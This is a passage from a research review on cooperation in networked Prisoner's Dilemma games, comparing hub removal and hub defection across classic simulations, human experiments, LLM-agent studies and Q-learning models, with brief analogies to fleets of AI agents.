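If the operator of the code-base fleet expanded it by copying the most productive agent, along with its instructions, memory, tools and list of agents it exchanges work with, this would resemble the newcomer rule. The resemblance is only an analogy, since none of these simulations involved AI agents. The model would describe such a fleet only if several conditions held.

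For a fleet to collapse this way, the operator's measure of success would have to reward free-riding, as it would if it counted completed tasks but ignored the time an agent saves others by testing and documenting its changes. If the operator gave enough credit for that work, defectors would have no advantage in being copied.

Cooperating would also have to take more work as the number of partners grows. Answering partners' questions takes more work with each added partner, but writing a test suite that everyone can use doesn't. If the work were fixed, a defector would save as much with 4 partners as with 40, so a denser network wouldn't increase the incentive to defect.

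Copies would need to keep most of the original's contacts, and those contacts would have to accept the copies. If an orchestrator assigned each copy new partners, nothing in the fleet would correspond to q. Agents would also need to differ in their working habits, and a copy would occasionally have to turn out differently from its original. A single update to a model shared by the whole fleet could change every agent at once, without the change spreading from one agent to another.

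The model removes agents at random, whereas an operator would probably retire those with the worst results. During an invasion, these would often be cooperators that defectors were exploiting, so defection would spread faster. After a collapse, a new cooperator surrounded by defectors would have the worst results, and the operator might retire it before other agents copied it.

If a fleet met these conditions, the number of working connections between agents would give little warning of collapse, because in the model it stays high until the defectors have taken over.

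## What happens when hubs are removed

A hub can also disappear, along with all its links. *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack* (Perc, 2009) compared the effects of deleting hubs and deleting agents at random.

Perc built Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 agents with four partners on average. In "error" runs, he deleted random agents. In "attack" runs, he repeatedly deleted whichever agent had the most remaining partners. He also removed any agents that lost all their partners. The game began after these removals, with half of the remaining agents cooperating. It used accumulated payoffs and the payoff-gap rule. He averaged each result over 200 runs.

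Deleting up to 6% of the agents at random made practically no difference at any level of temptation. About 70% of agents in such a network have only two or three partners, so random deletions rarely hit a hub. Even when 6% are deleted, each hub has a 94% chance of surviving and loses only about 6% of its partners.

Attacks did far more damage, especially when the temptation b was high. At b = 2, deleting the 150 best-connected agents (3%) reduced the share of cooperators by 87%, which would take a network from 80% cooperators to about 10%. At low b, the loss was much smaller as long as Perc deleted only a few hubs. His explanation is that cooperation doesn't need hubs when the temptation is low, since even a lattice can sustain it.

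Losing the best-connected agents may not do the most damage. *Steering cooperation* (2024) cites evidence that an agent's wider neighbourhood can predict its effect on cooperation better than the number of direct connections it has.

### Fewer hubs or a broken network?

Perc offers two explanations for the damage. One is that attacks make the agents' degrees more even. He measured unevenness as the variance of the degrees divided by their average. Attacks reduced this ratio steeply, while random deletions hardly changed it.

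The usual formula for degrees in a Barabási–Albert network gives the top 3% of agents about 14 partners or more each, and the largest hub around 150. Removing this top 3% lowers Perc's measure by roughly four fifths. The best-connected agents that remain have about ten partners each. At b = 2, a cooperator with ten cooperating partners earns more than a defector only if the defector exploits fewer than five cooperators.

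The other explanation is that the network breaks into disconnected pieces. Perc calculated that this happens once an attack has removed about 2.8% of the agents, close to the point where the loss of cooperation levelled off at high b.

This idea goes back to *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), which studied the effect of deleting nodes from networks without a game. In a scale-free network of 10,000 nodes, deleting a random 5% left the average distance between nodes unchanged, but deleting the 5% with the most links doubled it. In a random network without hubs, the choice of nodes made little difference. When the most connected nodes were deleted first, the scale-free network broke into small pieces once about 18% of its nodes were gone.

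That network had the same average degree as Perc's and grew by the same rule, so 2.8% looks much too low. Perc took his formula from *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, by Cohen, Erez and colleagues. For networks with this degree distribution, the formula gives about 2.5% if the least connected agents have one partner, but about 21% if they have two. Every agent in Perc's networks starts with at least two partners.

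Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2001), in *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"*, confirm that the number of agents with a single partner matters a great deal. They also correct an approximation in the formula. In their version, a randomly linked network breaks up when

Σ k(k − 1)P(k) = average degree before the attack

where P(k) is the original share of agents with k partners and the sum covers only the agents that remain. An agent with one partner adds nothing to the sum, because a path that reaches it can't continue. For Perc's kind of network, the sum is 4.5 when all agents with up to five partners remain and 3.4 when only those with up to four do. It reaches the required value of 4 when about 17% of agents are gone, close to the 18% that Albert and colleagues found.

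So most of Perc's network was probably still connected when cooperation collapsed, which makes the loss of hubs the better explanation. But the attack also removes about a third of the links, and Perc's simulations can't separate the effect of losing hubs from the effect of losing links.

### When new agents replace the lost ones

Ichinose, Tenguishi and Tanizawa (2013), in *Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change*, kept the number of links constant. They also used 5,000 agents and the payoff-gap rule, but in each round one agent left and a newcomer with a random strategy joined. If the departing agent had more links than the newcomer, the simulation placed the extra links elsewhere in the network.

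Cooperation was lowest when the best-connected agent left each round and new links went to random agents. It was also low, even at small b, when the best-connected agent left and new links favoured well-connected agents. The total number of links never fell, so the loss of hubs must have caused much of the drop in cooperation.

The results also qualify Perc's finding that random losses are harmless. Ichinose and colleagues ran the game for 10,000 rounds before measuring anything, and by then random departures had replaced about 86% of the original agents, including hubs. Cooperation stayed fairly high if new links favoured well-connected agents, because this rebuilt the hubs, but fell if new links were random. A network can therefore survive a single round of random losses because most hubs remain, but long-term turnover is harmless only if new hubs form.

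Removing the best-connected agent every round is an extreme test, since a new hub has no time to form. The results are weak evidence about how well a network would recover from losing one hub.

### Removing a leader compared with switching it

Neither study removed a hub from a population that had already settled into cooperation. Perc made the deletions first, then started the game from a random mixture of strategies on links that never changed. His figures compare the final levels of cooperation on two different networks, so they don't show how fast cooperation would fall if a hub vanished. Cooperation might also fall less than his figures suggest, since an established core of cooperators can survive conditions in which a new one wouldn't form.

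The earlier example of a leader with 57 partners can show how the two kinds of disturbance differ. As before, b = 1.75, everyone else has eight partners, and agents copy their richest partner. This time, two defectors each exploit eight of the leader's followers, so 16 followers have a defecting partner and 41 don't. Each defector earns 14, but its victims keep cooperating because the leader earns 57. The table shows the next round if the leader disappears or starts to defect.

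| | Leader removed | Leader switches |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the 41 followers without a defecting partner | 7 (was 8) | 7 (was 8) |
| Their richest partner | A cooperator with 8 | The leader, a defector with 99.75 |
| Payoff of the 16 exploited followers | 6 (was 7) | 6 (was 7) |
| Their richest partner | A defector with 14 | The leader, a defector with 99.75 |
| Followers that defect next | 16 | 57 |

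Removing a hub and switching it to defection both lower each follower's income by one unit, because a cooperator earns zero from a defector and zero from a missing partner. But followers can copy a hub that has switched. After a removal, a follower starts to defect only if it already has a defecting neighbour. If everyone in the network cooperated, removing hubs could not create any defectors, whereas switching one hub could spread defection to the whole population. On the lattice, deleting the centre of the 3×3 block did as much damage as switching it only because all the other members had defecting neighbours.

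The gap widens in the next round. The 16 new defectors earn 10.5 each and have 96 cooperating partners between them. If those partners' other contacts were as varied as in a random network, about 90% would also have a cooperating partner that earned more than 10.5, so about ten would defect, compared with about 135 after a switch. Defection could still spread from those ten.

Under the payoff-gap rule, the effect of removing the leader is harder to notice. An exploited follower's chance of copying its defecting partner rises only from 6.25% to about 8% per round. The more important effect is on followers that have switched to defection. While the leader is there, each has a 5.5% chance per round of copying it and cooperating again. Without the leader, they lose that chance, and cooperation could erode slowly.

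Recovery also differs because, on a fixed network, a removed hub leaves a permanent gap, whereas a switched hub can eventually lead again. If agents can change partners, the gap matters less, because defectors looking for new partners may find another leader. Losing 57 of about 40,000 links would hardly affect that search. Recovery should then be faster after a removal than after a switch, because fewer agents will have defected.

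*Simultaneous Degradation of Percolation and Cascade Robustness Under Targeted Hub Removal* (2026) compares removing hubs with making them easier to change, using a simpler process in which agents have no payoffs and adopt a change once a set share of their partners has. At a threshold of 22%, a hub with 100 partners needs 22 of them to change first, so hubs usually stop a change from spreading. Removing the hubs raised the average reach of a change from 0.28% of the network to 18.7%, while keeping them but lowering their threshold to 1% raised it to 95%. Removing a hub stops it from blocking the change but also removes the links that could spread it.

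### When low earners drop out

A removal can also cause further removals. *Cascade of elimination and emergence of pure cooperation in coevolutionary games on networks* (Wang, Yang and Lai, 2010) models agents that drop out when their income falls below a tolerance. Each departure lowers the income of the agent's partners, some of whom may then drop out too. Sometimes only cooperators remained.

For example, suppose agents drop out if they earn less than 3, and b = 1.75. A defector exploits three cooperators and earns 5.25. Each victim also plays with a cooperating hub and two other cooperators, so it earns 3. If the hub disappears, the victims earn 2 and drop out. The defector then earns nothing and drops out too. The victims' other partners each go from four cooperating partners to three, so they still earn 3 and stay. The cascade ends with no defectors.

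This outcome depends on the victims dropping out before they compare payoffs. If they compared payoffs first, they would copy the defector. Each would then earn 3.5 from its two remaining cooperating partners and survive.

A population of pure cooperators also isn't necessarily a good outcome. In the example, the network loses its one defector, but it also loses the hub and three cooperators. The share of cooperators rises to 100%, but fewer of them are left. Similarly, an operator that retired AI agents with poor results could end up with a fleet of careful agents that is too small to do the work.

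### Limiting the size of hubs

Limiting how many partners an agent can have can make a population less dependent on single agents. With a limit of 20, a leader that started to defect would have 20 direct followers instead of 57. But a leader with so few partners might earn too little to keep exploited followers cooperating.

In the 2001 simulations with changing partners, a leader limited to 20 partners, all of them cooperators, would still out-earn the best-connected defector when the temptation to defect, b, was 1.55, but not when it was 1.75. The limit wouldn't affect defectors, since none of them had more than 14 partners on average. It would therefore make the network safer at low temptation but could end cooperation at high temptation. Perc's attacks, which left a network without large hubs, also reduced cooperation most when b was high.

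Very large hubs can be a problem too. In *Making new connections towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2008) started with a lattice where each agent had four partners. Whenever an agent passed on its strategy, it gained a new partner from among its partners' partners. All growth stopped once any agent reached a set maximum number of partners. Without growth, cooperation died out at b = 1.115. With a maximum of 50, about 66% of agents still cooperated at b = 1.24.

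Cooperation peaked when the maximum number of partners was between 50 and 70, and was lower at 200. Szolnoki and colleagues explain that at 200 the largest hubs had separate neighbourhoods, so a cooperating hub could rarely convert a defecting one. However, a higher maximum also gave everyone more time to gain partners, making the population more like a well-mixed one. The optimum therefore isn't a recommended hub size for a network where the other agents' degrees stay the same. In a similar model, *Evolution of interactions and cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2011) found that more new links could help at low b, while an intermediate number was best at high b.

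Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and Moreno (2011), in *Cooperation in scale-free networks with limited associative capacities*, left the links in place and limited how many partners an agent could choose to play with in each round. When cooperators bore a cost for each partner, a limit raised cooperation if the benefit was large relative to the cost and lowered it if the benefit was small. A limit of ten or fewer partners always lowered cooperation. When cooperation had no direct cost, a moderate limit made little difference.

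An agent could play more games than this limit, because it also had to play with everyone who chose it. By their formula, a hub with 100 partners and a limit of 20 still played about 96 games per round. Two linked agents skipped a game only if neither chose the other, which could happen only if both had more than 20 partners. The limit therefore cancelled about 1% of games, all between hubs. Poncela and colleagues attribute the benefit to lower costs, but less contact between hubs may also have helped.

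Other results suggest that contact between hubs should be limited, at least when the temptation to defect is high. Perc, Szolnoki and Szabó (2008), in *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation*, gave some agents on a lattice a greater ability to spread their strategy and let them occasionally play each other over long distances. As the temptation b rose, cooperation did best with fewer of these influential agents and very little contact between them. In a different model, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) removed links between the best-connected pairs of agents, which lowered the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs.

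Another option is to keep the hubs large but make them change strategy less often. In *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation* (2023), cooperation did better when agents with more partners updated less often, and it usually died out when they updated more often. A cooperating hub that rarely updates gives its partners time to copy it before it can copy a defector. The operator of a fleet of AI agents could similarly require a review before a widely copied agent changes its working habits. This would make a switch less likely, but it wouldn't help if the agent crashed.

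## Do people and language models show the hub effect?

In the simulations so far, cooperating hubs matter because other agents copy those with higher payoffs. People and language models don't necessarily do this. In experiments with both, cooperation was about as common on a network with hubs as on one without them. How the hubs behave can still affect cooperation, at least among language models.

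### People on a lattice and on an uneven network

In December 2011, 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón played the Prisoner's Dilemma online for real money. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, placed 625 of them on a lattice with four partners each. The other 604 played on a network where each had 2 to 16 partners. In each round, a student either cooperated with all partners or defected against all of them. Playing with a defector earned nothing, mutual cooperation earned 7 units, and exploiting a cooperator earned 10, so b was about 1.43 (10/7).

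At this level of temptation, the payoff-gap rule leads most players to cooperate on scale-free networks and almost none to cooperate on lattices. Among the students, cooperation fell from about 60% to 40% and then more slowly to about 30% on both networks. Over all 51 rounds, it averaged 37% on the lattice and 41% on the uneven network. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute this small gap mainly to a difference in the first rounds.

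The uneven network had few large hubs. According to the formula for its degrees, about 57% of the students had only two partners, and fewer than 20 students had ten or more. Cooperation showed no clear trend with the number of partners, but the data for hubs come from very few people.

The students then played another 59 rounds in which their partners changed every round. Cooperation averaged 29% on the lattice and 32% on the uneven network. It's hard to say whether fixed partners had helped in the first part, because everyone played the two parts in the same order and may have become less cooperative with experience.

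### Responding to cooperation instead of earnings

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues explain the result by moody conditional cooperation, a rule in which a person's next move depends on how many partners just cooperated and on the person's own last move. The table shows how often students cooperated at the two extremes, as estimated from straight lines fitted to their choices.

| Network and student's last move | No partner cooperated | All partners cooperated |
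|---|---:|---:|
| Lattice, cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Lattice, defected | 35% | 20% |
| Uneven network, cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| Uneven network, defected | 31% | 28% |

Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if their partners had cooperated too. On the lattice, students who had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their partners had, which looks like exploitation. When the researchers moved each student's sequence of choices to a random position in the network, the link with the partners' behaviour disappeared. The differences in earnings students saw around them did not predict their next move.

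This rule leaves hubs with no special role. It depends on the share of partners who cooperate, and a hub sees roughly the same share as anyone else. Let c be the overall level of cooperation, and let P_C and P_D be the chances of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. The level is steady when

c = P_C × c + P_D × (1 − c)

With the fitted lines, this gives about 37% on the lattice and 39% on the uneven network, close to the observed averages. The lines come from the same data, so the match isn't independent evidence, but it shows that the students' average response can explain the result without a hub effect.

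A model based on an earlier experiment gives more independent support. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) simulated 10,000 agents of three types: some mostly cooperated, some mostly defected, and the rest were moody conditional cooperators. The agents' rules came from people's behaviour in a lattice experiment (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*). Cooperation was practically the same on a lattice, on a random network, on a Barabási–Albert network and in a well-mixed population. The model doesn't reproduce the slow decline among the students, which may have come from conditional cooperators giving up and defecting.

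The fitted rule also suggests that a defecting hub would do little harm. Suppose a student on the uneven network has two partners, a hub and someone who cooperates 40% of the time. The student would cooperate about 40% of the time if the hub always cooperated and 38% if it always defected, according to the fitted lines. By contrast, in the simulations where agents copy their richest partner, all 57 of a leader's followers defected one round after it did. However, the fitted lines describe average responses to partners whose behaviour varied. People might respond more strongly to a partner who had cooperated for 50 rounds and then stopped.

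*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) offers another explanation for the same choices, fitting a model in which people weigh their own gain against conforming to what others around them do.

### Do people copy higher earners?

The experiment did not fully test the hub effect, because the students couldn't see how much a hub earned in total. For each partner, a student saw the partner's earnings divided by the partner's number of partners and multiplied by the student's own number of partners. Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 partners, ten of whom cooperate, so it earns 70. A defector with two cooperating partners earns 20. A student whose only two partners were this hub and this defector would see 8.75 for the hub and 20 for the defector.

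The display therefore turned accumulated payoffs into average payoffs. In simulations, averaging removes most of the benefit of hubs, so equal cooperation on the two networks is less surprising. Showing the totals would have changed nothing if people ignore earnings, but other experiments suggest that they don't always ignore them.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play on lattices of 16 and showed some of them their partners' total earnings. Cooperation fell from about 50% to 30% whether or not people had this information. A regression linked the information to somewhat less cooperation, but it treated each person's 50 choices as independent observations. The clearer difference was that people who could see earnings were more likely to copy a more successful partner, and more so when the gap in earnings was larger.

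An experiment with 400 people shows why such copying is hard to detect. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found that about 75% of choices matched the last move of the highest-earning partner. But that partner had nearly always defected, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be copying. Copying was only slightly more common than expected by chance, which was estimated by randomly rearranging the groups.

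Copying of this kind would mostly spread defection. People also switched at random too often for clusters of cooperators to form. Grujić and colleagues fitted three rules to the data and simulated larger lattices, and the lattice didn't increase cooperation under any of them. But lattices have no hubs, so we still don't know whether people would copy a cooperating hub if they could see its total earnings.

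Fixed networks may also help people cooperate for reasons unrelated to hubs. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* reports high, stable cooperation when the benefits of cooperating are larger than the number of partners. Grujić and Lenaerts apply this condition to a general Prisoner's Dilemma by calculating

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

which gives 5 for their payoffs and about 5.7 for those in Aragón. Both values exceed the four partners on the lattice, yet cooperation fell in both experiments. The condition is therefore not enough by itself.

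### Language models on the same networks

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) replaced the students with language models but kept the networks, the payoffs and the number of rounds. Each prompt listed the agent's last choice and payoff, and each partner's last choice and adjusted payoff. The prompts called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make the agents less likely to recognise the game.

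The researchers first compared nine models with publicly available weights on the lattice. Levels of cooperation differed widely, and Qwen3 32B cooperated the most. Modified versions of the same model also behaved differently from the originals. The researchers used Llama 4 for the main comparisons because its average cooperation was closest to the students'. That choice partly explains why it resembles people in average cooperation, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two networks.

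The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lattice, fixed partners | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed partners | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, new partners each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, new partners each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

With fixed partners, the uneven network raised the models' cooperation by only about 2 percentage points. As with the students, the adjusted payoffs hid the hubs' total earnings. The result shows that uneven degree alone doesn't produce much cooperation, but the experiment didn't test what would happen if the agents could see that a cooperating hub had high total earnings.

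Cooperation rates varied much more between agents on the uneven network than on the lattice. If 625 identical agents each had a 29.1% chance of cooperating in each of 51 rounds, luck alone would give their cooperation rates a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The lattice's was 6.9, so the agents there behaved almost identically. On the uneven network, luck would produce 6.5 points, but the actual figure was 14.8. Since every agent ran on the same model, most of the extra variation probably came from their positions in the network. An agent's number of partners may therefore affect how often it cooperates, even though the network's average hardly changes.

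The models also responded differently from people. On the lattice, people repeated their last move 64% of the time and Llama 4 agents 58%. These rates and the average levels of cooperation imply that people cooperated about 51% of the time after cooperating and 28% after defecting. Llama 4 agents cooperated about 28% of the time after cooperating and 30% after defecting, so their own last move made almost no difference on average.

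The models' responses to partners were often steeper than people's and didn't follow a straight line. On the lattice, their response after defection went in the opposite direction from people's. Their chance of cooperating after cooperation differed from the human figure by 39 points on average. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random reduced this gap to 25 points, but the rule still didn't match people's.

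The shape of agents' response to the share of partners who cooperate could explain why the networks differed by 12 points when partners changed every round. If the response is a straight line, only the average share matters, but if it is curved, the number of partners matters too, because agents with few partners see extreme shares more often. When 30% of agents cooperate, an agent with two random partners sees no cooperation 49% of the time, compared with 24% for an agent with four. This possible explanation doesn't require anyone to copy hubs, and no hub could keep a stable group of followers when partners changed every round.

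Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to fleets of AI agents. The prompt described the models' partners as human, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this wording had a substantial effect. The nine models also date from 2025 or earlier, and they differed so much from one another that it is risky to assume newer ones would behave the same way.

### Giving the hubs a different personality

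The hubs in these experiments had no special disposition, because the students were placed at random and the Llama 4 agents all ran on the same model. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) tested what happens when the hubs differ in disposition from everyone else.

Qiu simulated 50 agents on a Barabási–Albert network with 96 links, using Llama 3.2 3B, a very small language model. Each agent's prompt described one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Agents could cooperate with some partners and defect against others. The prompt included the agent's history with the partner, the partner's personality type and the share of the agent's partners that had cooperated in the last round. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so defecting always earned more in a single round.

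In one version, Qiu assigned all personalities at random. In the other two, the five best-connected agents shared a personality, cooperative in one version and calculating in the other. The cooperative type's description included valuing "harmony and cooperation", while the calculating type was goal-oriented and disliked "weaknesses and inefficiency". The table shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated, averaged over the rounds.

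| Simulation | Mixed personalities | Cooperative hubs | Calculating hubs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 agents, main run | 43.8% | 67.5% | 28.0% |
| 50 agents, second run | 56.5% | 70.4% | 36.8% |
| 50 agents, third run | 49.2% | 54.8% | 27.5% |
| 100 agents | 46.0% | 66.9% | 31.0% |
| 300 agents | 46.2% | 61.5% | 38.8% |

The direction of the effect was the same every time, but its size varied. Cooperative hubs raised cooperation by 24 points in the main run but only 6 in the third. Calculating hubs lowered it by 16 to 22 points in the three small networks. In the larger networks, Qiu again changed the best-connected 10%, or 30 of 300 agents, so the results don't show what one or two hubs could do in a large fleet.

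When Qiu gave all agents mixed personalities and compared different networks, the scale-free network had less cooperation (42%) than a regular network with four partners per agent (48%). The scale-free network also had less cooperation in two further runs with Llama. These results are consistent with the finding that an uneven network alone doesn't raise cooperation.

In the classic simulations, payoff copying turns the hubs into cooperators. That couldn't happen in Qiu's experiment, because the agents never saw what others earned and their personalities never changed. Instead, Qiu made the hubs cooperative directly. The networks in the other two experiments had hubs, but nothing made them more cooperative than anyone else.

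Much of the cooperation also depended on the personality prompts. Without any information about personality, pairs of Llama agents cooperated only about 7% of the time. Qiu also compared the networks using small Gemma and Qwen models, and cooperation on the scale-free network was only 18% with Gemma and 6% with Qwen. The large effect of the hubs' personality comes from Llama 3.2 3B and may not hold for models that respond less strongly to personality descriptions.

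### How much comes from the hubs' own links?

Part of the effect follows from how Qiu measures cooperation. In a network like this, the best-connected tenth of agents typically has about 30% of all link ends. About 50 of the 96 links would then involve at least one hub, and perhaps five of those would join two hubs. If the hubs cooperate more, the total for these links rises even if no other agent changes its behaviour.

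Qiu's experiments with isolated pairs give a rough estimate of how often both agents on a link cooperate. Personality types of the same broad kind as the cooperative hubs cooperated 76% of the time, and those of the same kind as the calculating hubs 22%. The average over all types was 49%. If two agents choose independently, a cooperative hub and an ordinary agent both cooperate 0.76 × 0.49 = 37% of the time. For a calculating hub and an ordinary agent, the figure is 11%. It is 58% for two cooperative hubs and 5% for two calculating hubs.

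Over the whole network, this makes a difference of about 15 percentage points between the two kinds of hub. The observed difference in the main run was 39.5 points, so the hubs' own choices would account for almost 40% of it.

This is probably a low estimate, because agents cooperated more on the network than in isolated pairs. If both agents cooperated on 43.8% of links and chose independently, each cooperated about 66% of the time. Raising the hubs' rates in the same proportion brings the cooperative hubs to 100% and the calculating ones to about 29%. The hubs' own choices then account for about 27 points, or two thirds of the difference. Both estimates assume a certain number of hub links and independent choices, but it seems plausible that the hubs' own choices account for roughly 40% to 70% of the difference.

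The rest would come from changes in other agents' behaviour, including how they treat the hubs. Some of these changes may be reactions to the personality label. In another of Qiu's tests, agents without a personality of their own cooperated more with partners whose label suggested a cooperative type. An operator's agents might not carry such labels, so a hub could have less influence on its partners.

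The best measure of a hub's wider influence would be how much cooperation on links between two ordinary agents changes when only the hubs are changed, with the network and the other 45 personalities kept the same. In Qiu's set-up, a hub can affect how its partners treat other agents only through the part of the prompt that gives the share of partners that cooperated in the last round.

When Qiu removed that information from the simulation with mixed personalities, cooperation on the scale-free network fell from 42% to 23%. Removing it while changing the hubs' personality would show how much of the hubs' effect depends on it. Giving the same personalities to five random agents would show how much of the effect depends on being a hub, since five random agents would have only about 19 links in total.

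A test of cascades would also need to change the hubs partway through a run. If cooperation between ordinary agents then fell first among the hubs' partners and later among agents further away, the change would be spreading through the network. If cooperation fell only on the hubs' own links, even a large drop in the overall rate would not be a cascade.

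## Learned copying and learned partner choice among AI agents

The models so far use a fixed rule for copying. An AI agent can instead learn from its own rewards, without looking at what anyone else earns. It can also consider a partner's history and change its behaviour after a shock. A hub's influence then depends on what the other agents have learned to respond to.

### Learning from rewards

Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each round, the agent updates this estimate:

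Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's highest estimate for any action there. The learning rate α determines how fast estimates change, and γ is the weight on future rewards. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, and the estimate for cooperating and the highest estimate in the next situation are both 10. A reward of 3 raises the estimate for cooperating to 10.2, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 9.9. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one.

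No other agent's payoff appears in this formula, so a hub's high payoff does not lead other agents to copy it. The hub can influence its partners only through the rewards they get from it and the situations it puts them in.

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let such learners choose their partners. In each round, every agent saw the last move of all the others and picked one to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with. The chosen agent couldn't refuse. Two cooperators earned 3 each and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator earned nothing.

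With random partners, the agents quickly learned to defect every time. With partner choice, they also began by defecting. After about 2,500 episodes of training, they had become better at picking partners that had just cooperated, and they exploited those partners. Because cooperators were picked more, they played more often and had more chances to earn. Agents then learned to defect against exploiters and cooperate with cooperators. After about 15,000 episodes, they mostly cooperated, and the majority played something close to tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move.

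Tit-for-tat can spread defection even though no agent compares payoffs. Suppose ten agents usually pick the same popular cooperator, and it defects once. The ten can see this and pick someone else in the next round. The popular agent still picks a partner of its own, and under strict tit-for-tat that partner defects against it. The partner's last move is now a defection, so the next agent it picks will defect against it. A single mistake can spread through the population this way, but only to one agent at a time. If the ten could not leave, they would all retaliate at once.

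An agent's popularity in this game depends on one visible move, so the agent can lose it in a single round. Learners that choose partners can still form lasting hubs. According to *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), clusters of cooperators can produce uneven networks in which cooperators have far more partners than others.

### Hubs that defect

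On a fixed network, Q-learning can reverse the hub effect. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed Q-learning agents on lattices and Barabási–Albert networks. Each agent chose one move for all its partners, based on how many of them were cooperating. Two cooperators each earned 1, while a defector earned 1.1 from a cooperator, who lost 0.1.

After two million rounds on the Barabási–Albert networks, agents with four partners cooperated the most, and the hubs hardly cooperated. By contrast, hubs are usually the most reliable cooperators when agents copy higher earners.

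Ku and colleagues' use of average payoffs probably doesn't explain the reversal. Averaging would remove most of the hub effect among imitators, because they compare their payoffs with those of others, but Q-learners don't make that comparison. On a fixed network, dividing a Q-learner's rewards by its number of partners scales all its estimates by the same factor, so the ranking of its actions stays the same.

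Ku and colleagues argue that hubs never form a good policy because of information overload. A hub with 100 partners has to learn what to do in 101 situations, one for each possible number of cooperating partners from 0 to 100, while an agent with four partners has only five to learn.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. On a lattice where agents had 12 partners, overload showed up as erratic behaviour, with agents switching strategy in about 14% of rounds. The hubs instead defected for very long stretches, which looks more like a settled habit than a failure to form one.

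The rewards alone don't explain why hubs in particular would form this habit. Defecting always earns 0.1 more per partner in the current round. A partner's cooperation is worth 1.1, or 0.99 if it comes one round later and γ is 0.9. An agent that looks one round ahead therefore earns more by cooperating if this makes each partner more than about 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. This threshold is the same for an agent with 4 partners as for one with 100. How strongly partners respond, or how easily an agent can detect their response, may differ.

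Cooperation on the lattice became negligible when Ku and colleagues lowered γ, the weight agents give to future rewards, to 0.7 or less. Another lattice study, *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found that cooperation among Q-learners did not fall to zero even when the temptation to defect was high. Some cooperation can therefore survive without hubs or payoff copying.

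If hubs already defect, a population has no cooperating leader to lose, but a hub that did cooperate could still start a cascade by switching to defection. Ku and colleagues found that agents were generally more inclined to cooperate when a larger share of their partners did. Suppose an agent has learned to cooperate only if at least three of its four partners do. If exactly three cooperate and one of them, a hub, switches, the agent defects in the next round. Its other partners may then have too few cooperating partners to meet their own thresholds, and defect too.

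This reaction needs no new learning, because the agent is following a rule it already has. Changing the rule takes longer. At α = 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old estimate, so about half of the original estimate remains after seven updates of the same action in the same situation. A learner might therefore defect immediately after a shock and only later learn whether defecting was a mistake.

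### Learning when to leave

Hubs cooperated in a model where agents could learn to leave partners that exploited them. Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, simulated 50,000 agents with four partners on average. Each agent learned separately how to treat each partner. At regular intervals, a cooperator with a defecting partner could also use Q-learning to decide whether to break the link. Agents found new partners by a fixed rule, under which those that mostly cooperated looked for other cooperators.

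The payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + D for exploiting a cooperator and −D for being exploited. Results depended on how often agents could leave:

| Chance to leave | Cooperation overall | Cooperation among hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | Above 90% for most D up to about 0.18 | Close to 100% |
| Every 100 rounds | Much lower, especially for D above 0.15 | No clear advantage over other agents |
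| Every 10,000 rounds | Partial recovery at low D | Partial recovery |

Weng and Lee describe the hubs as anchors that stabilise the network. When agents could leave their partners every round, well-connected agents were much more likely to switch from defection to cooperation than the other way round. This shows that the hubs were reliable cooperators, but not that they stabilised the network. To test that, the researchers would have had to remove some hubs or make them defect.

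Treating each partner separately may explain why these hubs cooperated when those of Ku and colleagues didn't. A hub with 100 partners faces 100 small learning problems, each with only three situations: both agents cooperated, one did, or neither did. It can also punish one defector without hurting the other 99. A hub that turned against a single partner would be far less disruptive than the leader in the original model, which has to treat all its partners the same.

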